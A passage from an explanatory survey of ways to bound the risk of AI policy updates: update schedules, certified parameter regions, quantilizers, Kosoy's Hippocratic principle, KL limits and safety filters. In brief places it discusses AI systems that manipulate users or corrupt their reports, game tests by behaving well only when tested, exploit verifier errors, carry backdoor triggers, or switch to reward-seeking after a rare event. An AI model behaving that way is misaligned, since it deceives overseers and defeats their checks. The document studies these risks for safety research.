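A developer can also reduce the number of harmful updates by updating less often. Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, assume that a system keeps collecting data and trains a new candidate policy in every period. The developer chooses in advance when to deploy the newest candidate. Frequent updates deliver improvements sooner, but noise in the data is then more likely to make a candidate worse than the policy it replaces. The developer aims to maximize average performance while keeping the expected number of harmful updates within a set limit.

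Waiting works because the expected improvement grows faster than the noise. Suppose performance rises by an average of 1 point a week, with a standard deviation of 2 points. After 16 weeks, the expected gain is 16 points, but the standard deviation is only 2 × √16 = 8 points. The new policy is worse than the old one only if the gain is more than two standard deviations below average, which happens 2.3 percent of the time.

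| Weeks between updates | Chance that an update is harmful | Expected harmful updates in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.3% | 0.7 |
| 25 | 0.6% | 0.12 |
| 36 | 0.13% | 0.02 |

Waiting a little more than twice as long cuts the expected number of harmful updates by a factor of almost 40. Zhou and colleagues prove a general version of this. If μ is the average rate of improvement, σ is the size of the noise, T is the number of periods and b is the budget, then for large T the best waiting time is roughly

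(2σ² / μ²) × ln(T / b)

with a smaller correction. The budget appears only inside the logarithm, so making it ten times stricter adds a roughly fixed amount to the waiting time instead of multiplying it by ten. Noise has a much larger effect, because doubling σ makes the wait four times as long.

The method trains candidates on many historical or simulated datasets, estimates how often each later candidate is worse than each earlier one, and then searches for the best schedule within the budget for harmful updates. In a simulation where learning was fast and not very noisy, with a budget of 0.01 harmful updates, the best schedule captured 82 percent of the gain from updating in every period, compared with 53 percent for updating at regular intervals. On data from a large trial of stroke treatments, the method did at least as well as the alternatives at every budget. When learning was slow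 and noisy, sometimes no update fit within the budget.

The logarithm depends on later candidates being better on average and on the noise being roughly normal. If training steadily makes a policy less safe, for example because the score leaves out some kind of harm, waiting longer makes the update worse. The chances of harm are also estimated from limited data, so a schedule that seems to fit the budget may exceed it.

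Zhou and colleagues also point out that their budget controls how often updates do harm but not how much harm they do. An update that raises a failure rate from 1 percent to 1.01 percent counts the same as one that raises it to 50 percent. A developer who cares about safety would have to also limit the size of the loss, or weight harmful updates by severity.

### Regions where every policy is safe

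Errors would not accumulate if every update stayed within a set of policies already proved safe. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for a region of values for a neural network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in which every model meets a chosen requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on an earlier task. They call this region a locally invariant domain. Developers may then train on any data with any algorithm, and the guarantee holds after any number of updates, provided that they move the result to the nearest point in the region whenever it falls outside.

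In the simplest version, the region is a box that gives each parameter its own permitted range. In a toy example, a model has two parameters, a and b, and is safe as long as 2a + b is at least 1. Both start at 1, so 2a + b = 3. If each parameter can vary between 0.4 and 1.6, the lowest possible value of 2a + b is 2 × 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.2, so every model in the box is safe.

The box also excludes some safe models. Setting a to 0.2 and b to 1.5 gives 1.9, which is safe, but the method would move a back up to 0.4. In a real network, the program can calculate only a cautious bound on the worst case, so the box may exclude many more safe models. The program searches for the largest box it can certify, but even a large box is useless if it excludes the changes the new task needs. A model that has to keep several earlier abilities must stay where all of their regions overlap, which leaves less room for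 each new task.

The starting model must meet the requirement, because the region has to contain it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that if the starting model fails the requirement, no update method can offer this guarantee, since the guarantee would have to hold even for an update that changes nothing. So the method enforces an absolute level of performance. A developer could turn this into a no-degradation criterion by setting the level to the starting model's performance, but that might leave almost no room to update the model. The requirement usually concerns average performance over a population, which the program has to estimate from a sample, so a small probability of error remains.

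*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) extends the idea to policies learned by reinforcement learning. Someone first labels the actions that could lead directly to an unsafe state. The starting policy must choose a safe action in every state where a dangerous one exists. The program then certifies a box of parameters in which every policy does the same. After each training step, it moves any parameter that has left the box back to the edge.

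They tested this on a small grid representing a frozen lake with holes in the ice. A policy that could safely cross one lake had to learn to cross a second with the holes in different places. They compared the method with ordinary further training and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to parameters that mattered for the first task. The table shows averages over ten runs.

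| Method | Dangerous states in the first lake handled safely | Attempts on the first lake with no unsafe move | Attempts on the first lake that reached the goal | Success on the second lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

After ordinary training, mistakes in a few states made most attempts unsafe because the policy reached those states on nearly every attempt. A tenth of SafeAdapt's safe attempts failed to reach the goal. In a second game, where an agent collects apples and avoids poisoned ones, all three methods had safe runs on the original task, but only SafeAdapt still chose safe actions in every dangerous state, including those its usual route avoided. On larger lakes, SafeAdapt kept its perfect safety record but performed slightly worse on the new task.

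The guarantee covers only the first lake. The policy can still fall into a hole in the second one, during training or afterwards, so if the conditions of use change, it needs a new list of dangerous actions and a new certificate. The method also requires a finite number of states and a policy that always picks its highest-rated action. Anisimov and colleagues note that the box might not contain any policy that does the new task well.

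### A disputed limit on learned safety gates

Instead of certifying a region, a developer could train a classifier to predict whether each proposed change is safe. *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, claims that over an endless series of changes, no such classifier can both keep the expected number of unsafe approvals finite and approve an unlimited number of safe changes.

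The argument assumes that safe and unsafe changes partly look alike to the gate. The chance of approving a safe change is then at most

C × (chance of approving an unsafe change)^β

where C is a constant and β is less than 1. For example, take C = 2 and β = 0.75, and let the chance of approving an unsafe change at step n be 0.01 / n². The total expected number of unsafe approvals is then about 0.016, but the total expected number of safe approvals is at most 0.17, even if the system runs forever. The gate will most likely never approve anything. In the companion theory paper, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026), Scrivens acknowledges that the bound is a standard inequality and the proof is short.

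The conclusion depends on the gate's evidence not improving over time. Wu and colleagues also let the permitted error shrink towards zero, but they collect more test data for later candidates, which makes good and bad ones easier to tell apart. Their tests can keep an 80 percent chance of approving an improvement, as long as improvements of the same size remain to be found. So the theorem is a problem for a classifier that uses little compute and looks at a fixed description of each change, but it doesn't rule out statistical testing in general.

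Scrivens tested 18 classifiers on changes to a small neural network that steers a robot around obstacles, and all of them failed the standard. Most kept approving unsafe changes at a fairly steady rate, so the expected number of unsafe approvals grows without limit, which is enough to fail. These failures provide little evidence about a gate whose permitted error shrinks. One classifier that Scrivens retrained during the run stopped approving anything after step 42, which fits the claimed trade-off better.

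The proposed alternative resembles a certified region. If a safe controller has a safety margin m, and a change of size 1 in its parameters can reduce that margin by at most L, then every controller within a distance m / L is also safe. For the robot, m was 0.326 and the estimate of L was 44.6, so the permitted distance was 0.0073. All 500 changes that Scrivens tried with this rule passed, and all were safe. But they were about 30 times smaller than the changes given to the classifiers, and no changes of that larger size passed.

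To move beyond the current region, the system can check its new controller and define a new region around it. The margin can shrink as this is repeated. In one run with a simulated arm that had to avoid obstacles, the margin fell from 0.046 to 0.001 over ten regions. In one of the five runs, the rule allowed six unsafe changes.

Scrivens also applied the method to further training of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, using an unproven estimate of L. With ten test prompts as the safety check, the model passed all 42 checks during training. With 50 prompts, it failed 20 of 49 checks, and the final model also failed.

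## Alignment proposals that bound risk by staying close to a trusted policy

Error budgets and certified regions work only for harm that somebody has defined and can measure. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, also worry about harm that nobody has defined. Several have proposed limiting how far a system's behaviour may depart from a policy that people trust, such as a careful human's. If the trusted policy rarely causes a particular kind of disaster, a policy close enough to it should rarely cause one either, even if nobody has defined that kind of disaster.

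### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is the simplest of these proposals. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action will cause the crash if that is the most profitable plan. A quantilizer ranks the trusted policy's possible actions by score, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one at random, with the same relative probabilities as under the trusted policy.

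Let p(a) be the probability that the trusted policy takes action a, and P(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. The quantilizer either drops an action or makes it at most 1/q times as likely, so

P(a) ≤ p(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding over all actions gives

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the trusted policy

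If the trusted policy's expected cost is 0.001 and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1. If a disaster costs 1 and everything else costs 0, a one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster can become a one-in-ten risk.

The risk rises a hundredfold if the disasters all score well. Suppose the trusted policy chooses evenly among 100,000 plans, of which 100 are disastrous, and the quantilizer chooses evenly among the 1,000 that score highest. If all 100 disasters are in that group, the quantilizer picks one 10 percent of the time. If the score has nothing to do with disaster, it picks one 0.1 percent of the time, as the trusted policy does. The first case is worrying because crashing the market may well be profitable.

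The bound holds even if the cost function is unknown. Because it must hold for every cost function, the quantilizer is also the best possible agent under such a guarantee. The factor 1/q must hold even when only one action has a cost, so no action may become more than 1/q times as likely as under the trusted policy. An agent gets the highest score by raising the probabilities of the best actions to that limit and dropping the rest.

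A quantilizer doesn't meet the strict no-degradation criterion, since its risk may be up to 1/q times the baseline's. With q = 0.01, the trusted policy's risk has to be at most a hundredth of the absolute limit to guarantee that the quantilizer stays within it. If no increase in risk over the baseline is allowed, q has to be 1, which makes the quantilizer identical to the trusted policy.

The cost also measures only harm, without subtracting any good. If ordinary human actions do a lot of both in the long run, the trusted policy has a high expected cost even though it is harmless on balance. A quantilizer could multiply the harm without keeping the good that offset it.

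A simple approximation is to draw N actions from the trusted policy and take the one with the best score. An action can be chosen only if it is drawn, which happens with probability at most N × p(a), so the same bound holds with N in place of 1/q.

### How ratios compound over many steps

The bound covers only one choice, so an agent that quantilizes separately at every step can do much more harm if the harm depends on a combination of steps. Suppose an agent picks two numbers between 0 and 1, the trusted policy picks them at random, and disaster follows exactly when both are above 0.875. The trusted policy has a 1 in 64 chance of disaster. An agent that takes each number from the top eighth causes disaster every time, which is 64 times as often. Quantilizing the pair as a single choice with q = 1/8 would make disaster at most 8 times as likely as under the trusted policy.

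If the total cost is the sum of a separate cost for each step, the factor stays at 1/q however many steps there are. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* uses a similar independence assumption to extend quantilizing to problems with many steps, and gives an efficient algorithm. The assumption can fail badly in principle. For example, a trading agent might buy or sell one share every minute, while the trusted policy chooses between the two by tossing a coin. Suppose a computer records each trade as a 0 or a 1 and, after a million trades, runs the record as a program. No single trade is more than twice as likely as under the trusted policy, but the sequence could spell out any program.

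Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, prove a bound that makes no such assumption. They require that in every state the new policy be at most α times as likely as the base policy to take any action. The probability of a whole run is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's responses. The environment is the same for both policies, so a run of T steps is at most α^T times as likely as before. Adding up all the unsafe runs gives

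P[unsafe run, new policy] ≤ α^T × P[unsafe run, base policy]

The factor grows quickly with the length of the run:

| Largest ratio per step (α) | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 2.7 |
| 1.01 | 1.10 | 2.7 | about 21,000 |
| 1.05 | 1.63 | 131 | more than 10²¹ |

With α = 1.05 and 100 steps, if the base policy fails in 0.1 percent of runs, the new policy can fail in at most about 13 percent. If the base policy fails in more than about 0.8 percent of runs, the bound allows the new policy to fail in all of them. To guarantee that the risk no more than doubles over 100 steps, no action may become more than 0.7 percent more likely.

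Cloete and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal in time without driving into a hazard. From about 10,000 runs of the base policy, they calculated an upper limit of 0.9 percent on its failure rate. To keep T small, they let the robot choose an action only a tenth as often and cut the maximum run length from 100 steps to 21. With α at 1.12, the guaranteed limit on the new policy's failure rate was about 10 percent, and the robot reached the goal 2 percent sooner. With α at about 1.25, the limit reached 100 percent.

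The policies were much safer than that. From 1,000 test runs at each setting, Cloete and colleagues inferred failure rates below about 2.5 percent for α between 1 and 1.25. That figure is above 0.9 percent even at α = 1, where the policy is the base policy, so part of it comes from having fewer tests. A policy trained under the ratio limit stayed near 2.5 percent even at α = 100, and reached the goal 14 percent sooner. Another policy first learned to drive straight at the goal, and the program then pulled it back to within the same ratio. This policy tended to go through the hazard. The bound at α = 100 is the same for both policies, so something other than closeness to the base policy made the first one safe.

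### The Hippocratic principle

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, takes the user as the baseline. Her Hippocratic principle requires that, by the user's own beliefs, an AI should not make things worse than they would be if the user acted alone. Formally, for every possible time T at which someone might measure the outcome,

E[ max(0, V(user alone) − V(AI)) ] ≤ ε

V is the expected value of the situation at time T, as the user would judge it. The outer average is over the AI's uncertainty about which world it is in and which user it has, and ε is a small tolerance. The maximum with zero prevents gains in one possible world from offsetting losses in another. Suppose the AI considers two worlds equally likely, and would gain 10 units in one and lose 1 in the other. Its average gain is 4.5, but the left-hand side is 0.5, so it fails the test unless ε is at least 0.5.

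Kosoy's argument for the principle is a version of the case that being no less safe than the baseline is enough. Suppose a user can either run a Hippocratic AI now or keep thinking about better designs. The user could keep thinking without the AI, so the principle implies that running it is at least as good by the user's own judgment. As with any baseline, the outcome can still be bad if the user would probably fail alone.

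She also argues that such an AI would accept changes to its own design. To resist, it would need a plan that stays close to what the user might do and still ends with the user reporting that things are going well. She thinks such a plan is unlikely to exist.

An AI can satisfy the principle by leaving every action to the user. To show that an AI can do better, Kosoy describes a protocol called Hippocratic timeline-driven learning. The user repeatedly reports a timeline, which gives the chance that they will have succeeded or failed by each future date if they carry on alone. The AI learns to predict what the user would do and report. It then quantilizes over a short period, with the user's policy as the trusted policy. The score is the chance of eventual success that the user would report at the end of the period. The AI then repeats the process from the new situation.

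The AI could raise the score by manipulating the user or hacking the reports. The protocol counts this corruption as failure, so the user's forecast of failure also bounds the chance of corruption. Suppose a user reports a 40 percent chance of eventual success and a 0.1 percent chance of failing this week. The chance of corruption this week is then at most 0.1 percent if the user acts alone, and at most 2 percent if an AI quantilizes with q = 0.05. If the AI's plan raises the expected report to 45 percent, at most 2 points of that can come from corrupted reports. The true chance of success is therefore at least 43 percent, assuming that uncorrupted reports are accurate.

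The limit is useful only because the period is short. Over the whole task, the same user expects a 60 percent chance of failure, and dividing 60 percent by 0.05 gives a limit of 1,200 percent, which rules out nothing. An early summary by another reader missed this and used the example of a user who was 99 percent sure of eventual success. Kosoy replied that people mostly want help with tasks where they expect to fail eventually, but not soon. The reader later added a note that the summary was not fully right. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* explains the principle and the protocol at greater length.

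### Two objections and Kosoy's replies

One commenter objected that the principle seems to require a kind of monotonicity, in which the AI can reach superhuman results only through situations that people recognise as good, and never through ones that look strange or frightening or that people can't judge. Chess programs beat humans partly with moves that most humans would call bad. The commenter conceded that a program restricted to moves that some group of people approve of could probably still beat everyone in the group. But people would approve of many of its best moves for the wrong reasons, so their approval would give less assurance.

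Kosoy replied that people can trust a step without understanding it if they trust where it came from. For example, someone who knows that a chess move came from an exhaustive search knows it is good. In her account, the user is good at judging, and the AI's advantage is access to information and actions the user lacks. She accepted the rest of the objection. An AI under her protocol would play much better chess than its user but worse than an unrestricted program, so it might not be able to compete with an unaligned AI, though she thought it might still be good enough.

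The other objection was that quantilizing many short periods gives a much weaker bound than quantilizing the whole task once. The commenter imagined an AI whose goal is to turn off the stars. At every step it picks the action that most advances this goal from those a human might plausibly take, and eventually it succeeds.

Kosoy answered that her AI has no long-term goal. In each period it tries only to improve the user's assessment at the end of that period. The commenter agreed that this avoids the stars example, but noted that it relies heavily on the user's assessments. A comment under *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* reports the same answer, that the protocol avoids the problem by treating the human as an oracle for expected utility.

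The reply works for the average outcome, because the AI subtracts the risk of corruption from the gain each time, but it doesn't keep the total risk low. At 2 percent a week, the chance of at least one corruption in a year is about 65 percent, compared with 5 percent for a user whose weekly risk is 0.1 percent. The gains would have to be large enough to outweigh the added risk, and a user who regards manipulation as much worse than ordinary failure might not want the trade. This is again the problem of small allowances adding up over a long series of updates.

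### Traps, and asking for help

Many theorems about learning agents describe only their long-run behavior. In *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Michael Cohen argues that an agent can't be safe for its entire lifetime with probability 1, even if it correctly learns what people value from what it observes. Some sequence of observations would presumably convince the agent that everyone would be better off dead. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a computer's memory, so there is a tiny probability that they write exactly that sequence. The agent can still be safe asymptotically, because over a long time the share of flipped bits settles at a very low rate, which a competent learner should be able to handle.

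Cohen says he would accept the risk from cosmic rays. His example shows that "never, with probability 1" is the wrong target for any physical machine. But asymptotic safety is a weak replacement, because an agent could cause a disaster in its first year and still meet it. Another commenter suggested an intermediate target, a bound on the probability that the agent is far from the best behaviour by a given date.

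Kosoy replied that her delegative reinforcement learning already gives more than asymptotic safety. On each round, the agent acts only if it is confident enough that a human advisor might take the same action. Otherwise it lets the advisor act. The agent generalises from what it has seen the advisor do, so it doesn't need to have seen the advisor in exactly that situation. It requires more confidence the further ahead it plans.

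The proof requires that the world have a finite number of states, that the advisor never fall into a trap (a mistake that permanently destroys long-term value), and that the advisor have at least a small chance of taking the best action. Under these conditions, the agent does nearly as well as possible if it cares enough about the distant future. Kosoy says a later version allows the advisor a small chance of falling into a trap.

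The advisor is in effect the initial safe policy, and the dispute was about whether such a policy exists. A commenter thought that in the real world it was usually impossible to keep the best course of events within reach. Kosoy thought that most reasonable-looking actions have no important irreversible consequences, so her assumptions could hold approximately. Her view is plausible for everyday office work, but less so for an agent that runs a power grid or has to stop another dangerous AI. Kosoy says the advisor could not stop such an AI alone.

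Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed a related agent in *Pessimism about unknown unknowns inspires conservatism* (2020). It considers a set of world models and picks the action with the highest expected reward under the worst of them. This pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent sometimes hands control to a mentor, which can be a human or a known safe policy. Cohen and Hutter prove that, if the agent is pessimistic enough and its models include the true one, it has a high probability of never causing an unprecedented kind of event. Its performance also eventually approaches or exceeds the mentor's, while the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. The agent therefore meets a no-degradation criterion for performance, but only in the long run. No computer could run this idealized agent exactly.

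### Why closeness to an imitator may not be enough

Developers of language models often use KL divergence to limit how far a policy departs from a fixed base policy. Trust-region methods also use it, but to keep each update close to the last policy. A quantilizer's KL divergence from its trusted policy is at most ln(1/q), or about 4.6 for q = 0.01. But a limit on KL divergence doesn't cap how much more likely the new policy makes each action, because it only limits an average over what the new policy does. With a total KL limit of 10, a policy can always do something that the base policy does only once in e¹⁰, or about 22,000, runs.

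A policy with a finite KL divergence from the base policy never does anything that the base policy never does. This strong guarantee only helps if the base policy is the one that people trust. A language model's base policy is usually an imitator, trained to predict what people write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a policy can stay close to an imitator without staying close to the people it imitates.

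Suppose a trusted person never presses a button, but an imitator presses it 1 percent of the time because its training data leaves that possibility open. A new policy identical to the imitator also presses the button 1 percent of the time, and its KL divergence from the imitator is zero. The trusted person's divergence from the imitator is about 0.01. But the new policy's divergence from the trusted person is infinite, because the new policy does something the person never does. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves that imitation improves as the number of demonstrations grows, but it bounds the expert's divergence from the imitator, which doesn't rule out this problem.

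More data might be expected to solve it, since the imitator would learn that the person never presses the button. Cohen and colleagues show that for an ideal imitator the problem hardly shrinks. Their imitator considers every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves, and gives more weight to hypotheses that a shorter program can express. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis about the person, and any simple event that has never happened.
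2. Write a second hypothesis that is identical until the event happens and then seeks reward by any means.
3. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ, so it starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.
4. The two make the same predictions until the event happens, so no amount of data from before it can separate them.
5. When the event happens, the imitator still gives the reward-seeking behaviour a share of at least about 2^−Δ.
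6. A trained policy can therefore switch to that behaviour at a total KL cost of at most about Δ bits.

If Δ is 20, the imitator gives the behaviour about one chance in a million, and switching to it adds at most about 14 nats of KL divergence from the imitator. This limit doesn't depend on how long the policy then runs or how safe the person was. More data helps only by using up simple events, so the next new one takes a longer program to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly. Makers of self-driving cars have a similar difficulty, since new road conditions keep turning up even with enormous datasets.

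They tested part of this on Mixtral, an open language model that was then close to the state of the art. One copy played a student. Another, trained further with rewards, played a teacher and received more reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The teacher had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 for a conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). It learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward, and once the conversation had gone quiet, staying quiet used almost none of the KL budget. The teacher used most of its budget on the first few replies.

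Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a worried student with silence, so the policy was probably further from real people than its KL budget of 10 suggests. Another language model, comparing transcripts, rated the original teacher above the one with a budget of 10 about 85 percent of the time, and above the one with a budget of 20 about 89 percent. Lengthening the conversation without raising the budget did not make silence rarer, and with a budget of 20 silence became more common. A low KL divergence per token can therefore be misleading, and developers should look at the total.

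The experiment supports the claim that training can push an imitator into simple behaviour that people would not show, without moving it far from its original policy. It doesn't test the claim that the most rewarding behaviour is also simple, because silence is simple for other reasons. A silent teacher is also far from catastrophic, and real language models only roughly resemble the ideal imitator in the proof.

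### A pessimistic imitator, and later work on KL limits

Cohen and colleagues attribute the problem to the imitator rather than to KL divergence. Total variation distance, another common measure, would be worse, because it lets a policy shift a little probability to any action, including ones the trusted person never takes. They propose replacing the principle "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

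Their imitator keeps every hypothesis that is still reasonably likely and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. Suppose there are three hypotheses, under which a person presses the button 0, 1 and 2 percent of the time and otherwise waits. The imitator gives pressing a probability of 0 and waiting a probability of 98 percent, and it asks for help in the remaining 2 percent of cases. If the true hypothesis is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. Any policy within a KL budget of the imitator is then within the same budget of the person, so the guarantee is as good as if developers had measured the budget from the trusted policy itself.

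The drawback is that the agent must ask for help. An earlier theorem by Cohen and others shows that the cubes of the request probabilities have a finite sum, so requests become rare, but they may never stop. If the probability at step t were 1/√t, the cubes would have a finite sum, but the agent would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps and keep asking forever. Cohen and colleagues also had no practical way to build the imitator. They suggest that a group of models might approximate it, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to rely on such a group without a strong argument that it covers every hypothesis that matters.

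Later papers do not support the stronger reading of a KL limit. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies models that learn to exploit mistakes in an automatic checker. A KL penalty limits how much the policy changes but not in which direction, so exploitation is guaranteed to stay rare only if it is rare in the reference policy and the divergence is small. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) shows that if the average KL divergence is κ, the rate of harmful answers can change by at most √(κ/2). A κ of 0.02 allows a change of up to 10 percentage points, and guaranteeing a change of at most 0.1 points requires a κ of no more than 0.000002. The bound applies only to the prompts and context in which κ was measured, so small values measured in one context during training did not bound the change in ordinary chat.

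Staying close to the reference policy also preserves its faults. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that if the original model can produce a bad output, the best policy under a KL penalty can too. In *Safety Instincts* (2025), researchers trained models to resist attempts to extract harmful answers. With a weak KL penalty, the model resisted 99.7 percent of attempts. With a penalty 100 times stronger, it resisted 93.6 percent, because it stayed closer to a less safe starting point. However, the weak penalty reduced the model's scores on general tests of reasoning and programming.

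Some developers have dropped the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two large training projects from 2025 that worked without it. One team argued that a model may need to move far from its starting point to reason better. The paper calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a faulty reward but does not repair the reward.

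### Keeping a cautious policy in reserve

A cautious, trusted policy can limit risk even if the new policy behaves nothing like it, as long as the trusted policy can take over in time. Wendl and colleagues use this idea in SOOPER, the algorithm they present in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. At each step, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the system takes the proposed action and then hands control to the trusted policy. If the total is below a fixed budget, the system takes the action. Otherwise, the trusted policy takes over.

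Suppose the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 6. The car may make a sharp turn if the pessimistic estimate of the turn's cost is 3, but the cautious policy takes over if the estimate is 5. The estimate includes a margin for uncertainty, which is large where the system has little data, so at first the car stays close to familiar situations. As data accumulate, the margin shrinks and the car can go further before it has to hand over. The system plans by training in a learned simulation, where a run ends as soon as the cautious policy would have taken over. The reward at that point is a low estimate of what the cautious policy would have earned from there, so the system learns to avoid a takeover only when it can do better.

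This avoids the compounding ratios of SPoRt, because the new policy may take actions that the cautious one never would. But the method needs a model of the world, and the proof assumes that the world's true behaviour lies within the model's stated uncertainty. It also assumes that the world changes smoothly, with known limits on how sharply, and that in every state the cautious policy has an expected cost no higher than that of the best policy within the budget. This last assumption is demanding, since the cautious policy may have to take over a car already moving fast towards an obstacle. If these conditions hold, then with high probability the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode.

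In practice, Wendl and colleagues estimated uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks, which is close to the approximation that Cohen and colleagues were reluctant to rely on where a catastrophe was possible. It worked well in smaller-scale tests. SOOPER stayed within its cost limit throughout training in five simulated tasks where the cautious policy came from a simulator with the wrong physics. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres, SOOPER roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward and stayed within the limit in all five repetitions.

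The budget is an absolute limit on expected cost, so the learned policy may be less safe than the cautious one. Lowering the budget to the cautious policy's own expected cost would prevent this, but the penalty for uncertainty would then put most cost estimates over the budget, and the cautious policy would be in control nearly all the time until the model became very accurate. The method also relies on resetting the system after each episode, and Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets as an open problem.

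## What formal guarantees add, and what they assume

The alignment proposals limit risk by relying on a trusted policy. Developers could instead try to prove that a system meets a written safety requirement, without comparing it with any earlier policy. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general version of this idea.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

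The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a proven upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. For a driverless shuttle, the world model might include the range of possible braking forces and pedestrian speeds. The specification might be that the shuttle never touches a pedestrian while moving, and the verifier would have to cover every combination the model allows.

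The world model, the specification and the verifier can each be weaker or stronger. The world model can be a learned black-box simulator, a model that experts have audited, or one derived from physics. The specification can range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete account of what people want. Skalse and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, with ordinary tests near the bottom and proofs that a person can read at the top. They count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees.

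Advocates of formal guarantees argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence. Testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A malicious developer could also hide a backdoor trigger that is cryptographically hard to find. And a test result applies only to conditions like those of the test. If a driverless car completes a million miles safely and human drivers then start driving more aggressively around such cars, its record no longer reflects current road conditions. A deceptive AI system could deliberately make its test results misleading by recognising tests and behaving well in them.

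Skalse and colleagues compare this with the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 percent per decade. This supports theory more than proof, because structural engineers' models give estimates rather than guarantees, as Andrew Dickson notes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024).

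### Overriding unsafe actions

A safety filter applies the idea to a single machine. It checks each action the learned policy proposes and replaces any that would take the machine out of the set of states from which it can always stay safe. The learned safety critic that blocked a robot's risky actions was an approximate filter of this kind.

Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 10 metres per second and can slow down by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. At 9 metres from the wall it hasn't crashed yet but can no longer avoid crashing, so the filter must already treat that state as unsafe. If the filter acts ten times a second, the car moves 1 metre between checks. At 11.5 metres the filter can let the policy continue, because the car can still stop from 10.5 metres. At 10.5 metres the filter brakes whatever the policy proposes, because another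 step at full speed would leave only 9.5 metres to stop.

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove that a safety filter need not make a learned policy perform worse, though engineers often assume it does. Their perfect filter allows every action after which the machine can certainly stay safe, and changes only the others. If developers train a policy with this filter on, the machine stays safe throughout training. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary reinforcement learning problems also converges with the filter. If the filter stays on after training, a policy that is nearly optimal with it earns nearly as much reward as the best safe policy could.

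The last result holds because the filter changes only dangerous actions. It replaces each one with a safe action, so learning with the filter on is an ordinary learning problem in which no action is dangerous. Every safe policy is still available, so the best policy with the filter on is as good as the best safe policy without it.

The theorem compares performance with that of the best safe policy, so a car that could finish faster by risking a crash does lose performance. It covers performance after enough training, not the speed of learning. It assumes that the world's rules don't change, that every run starts in a safe state and that a perfect filter is available. A filter that started braking at 30 metres would be safe, but it might rule out the best safe policy.

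Oh and colleagues tested two imperfect filters on a simulated car. In one task the car had to reach a goal among pillars, and in the other it had to drive fast around a circle inside walls. Exact methods for finding the safe states don't scale beyond about six state variables, and the car had more than 40 observations, so they trained neural networks to approximate those states. One filter relied directly on a network's estimate and allowed some violations, though fewer than either of two unfiltered methods. The other simulated each proposed action followed by an attempt to stop, and allowed the action only if the car would stop safely. It had no violations in five training runs of each task. By the end of training, both filtered methods performed at least as well as the unfiltered ones.

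The second filter could presumably predict the car's motion with the same physics as the test, but on a real road a filter has only a model of the brakes. If a wet road cuts the braking rate from 5 to 4, the car in the example starts braking at 10.5 metres and hits the wall at 4 metres per second, even though the filter works as designed.

### Zero violations in a partly unknown system

Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, study how little a controller can know and still guarantee zero violations. In their setting,

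rate of change of the state = drift + effect of the controls

and the drift is unknown. They prove that a controller that sees only the current state cannot guarantee safety, even if it knows exactly what its controls do. Imagine a boat at the edge of the safe zone above a waterfall. Its position doesn't reveal the current, and whatever thrust the controller chooses, a strong enough current would carry the boat over.

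A very short history can be enough. If the engine was pushing the boat upstream at 2 metres per second and the boat was moving downstream at 1, the current must be 3. The current changes smoothly with position, so a thrust slightly above 3 holds the boat for the moment, and the controller keeps repeating the calculation. Unlike the no-degradation argument, such a controller doesn't need a safe starting policy.

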